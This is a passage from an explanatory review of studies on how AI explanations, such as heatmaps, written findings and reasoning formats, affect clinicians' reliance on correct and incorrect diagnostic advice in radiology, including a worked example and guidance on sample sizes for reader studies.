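The larger studies with clinicians mostly tested other kinds of explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, with advice such as "pneumonia" that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. The written explanations described the evidence for the suggested condition in sentences like those in radiology reports. Like ranked lists of concepts, they named things that a reader could look for in the image.

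Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They agreed with the advice more often overall (67.3% of the time, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). This made them more accurate in some cases where the advice was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

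Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from the advice. When the advice was wrong, explanations that described the X-ray more accurately misled clinicians more. Clinicians were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when the written explanation was in the more correct half than when they saw no explanation.

Almost 78% of participants nevertheless ranked the written explanations first or second among the four conditions. Participants also thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although their advice was equally accurate. A developer relying on these preferences would have chosen text alone, which led to the most mistakes when the advice was wrong.

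A study can't detect over-reliance if its advice is always right. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed 222 physicians X-rays with correct written advice, either with or without marks on the relevant area. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.66% (P = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.41%, which was not statistically significant. But a physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%, so these gains could come from careful checking or from greater willingness to agree. The written advice included findings in both conditions, so the study tested the effect of the marks, not of the findings.

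Explanations can also improve experts' performance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the model's prediction with a heatmap had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the prediction (P = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain must have come from healthy X-rays, where accuracy was about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. The heatmaps reduced false alarms, but we can't tell from these figures whether the radiologists became better at rejecting the model's mistakes or followed an accurate model more often.

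The format of an explanation can also affect whether clinicians follow wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for a language model's advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic accuracy, 7.2% higher than advice without an explanation. According to a trade-press summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, it also helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately, while a list of several possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

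*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, likewise found mixed results. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust broadly matched how good the AI system was, and in at least one of these, explanations helped them accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But three of the 11 reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

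### When a wrong finding is a warning

A clinician can treat a wrong finding as a warning about the diagnosis only if the clinician can see that the finding is wrong, and if wrong findings are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. Its list of findings contains a visible mistake for 12 of the 20 patients it misdiagnoses (60%) and for 16 of the 80 it diagnoses correctly (20%).

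| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Share of diagnoses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistake in the list | 16 | 12 | 43% |
| No visible mistake | 64 | 8 | 11% |

A clinician who spots a mistake should look again, because the chance that the diagnosis is wrong has risen from 20% to 43%. But the diagnosis is still more likely to be right than wrong, so automatically rejecting all 28 diagnoses would discard 16 correct ones to avoid 12 errors. If visible mistakes were equally common with right and wrong diagnoses, spotting one would not change the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Developers can make this table from their test images, with a clinician judging which mistakes are visible.

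People may reject correct advice because a concept shown with it is wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the birds that the model labelled correctly, Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong concepts displayed with each bird. For people who could not edit the concepts, each additional wrong one multiplied the odds of accepting the correct label by 0.72, although the confidence interval was wide (0.32 to 1.59). The odds did not fall for people who could edit, and the difference between the two groups was significant (P = 0.042). Perhaps those who could edit corrected the concept, saw that the label stayed the same and concluded that the mistake didn't matter.

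If the model responds sensibly to corrections, there is good reason to let clinicians edit its findings, because they otherwise have to guess which false findings affected the diagnosis. If removing a false "Enlarged Heart" leaves a diagnosis of cancer unchanged, that finding should worry the clinician less. If removing a false "Mass" changes the diagnosis to "healthy", the clinician has found a probable cause of the wrong diagnosis.

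A correct-looking list is most dangerous when its findings fit several diseases, like the consolidation in the earlier four-case table. The clinician has to judge whether consolidation is good evidence for cancer, which is a question about the model's second stage. Similarly, one type of explanation in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* helped radiologists notice errors about individual lesions, but not assess how the AI system had used the lesions to determine the cancer's stage.

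Whether a model predicts the diagnosis or the findings first may also affect how persuasive its mistakes are. The model in Kayser and colleagues' study predicted a condition and then generated an explanation for it, so even a wrong condition came with a supporting explanation. A bottleneck model predicts its findings first, so a wrong diagnosis may come with findings that visibly don't fit. But displaying only the findings that support the diagnosis, as XpertCausal does, hides some of these contradictions. Developers could test whether clinicians reject more wrong diagnoses when the display also includes the strongest finding against each diagnosis.

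### Including enough wrong advice

Such a test needs many more wrong diagnoses than most reader studies include. Researchers need about 370 answers to wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55% to 65% on those answers. Bogani and colleagues had about 170. Even 370 is an underestimate, because answers from the same person or about the same image tend to be similar.

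Researchers can collect more answers to wrong advice by recruiting more clinicians or by including more of the model's mistakes. Too many mistakes would make the model look unreliable and change how clinicians treat it. Kayser and colleagues chose an accuracy of 70% as a compromise. At that accuracy, a study with 40 images per clinician would include 12 with wrong advice, and each group of 31 clinicians would provide about 370 answers to those images.

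The average from such a study would be too pessimistic for a model that is right 90% of the time in practice. Researchers can correct for this by weighting clinicians' accuracy with right and wrong advice by how often the model gives each in practice. If clinicians are right 88% of the time with right advice and 55% of the time with wrong advice, their average is 78% in the study and 85% in practice. The correction assumes that clinicians would respond to each kind of advice as they did in the study. They might check a more reliable model less often, and their accuracy with wrong advice could then be lower than the study suggests.
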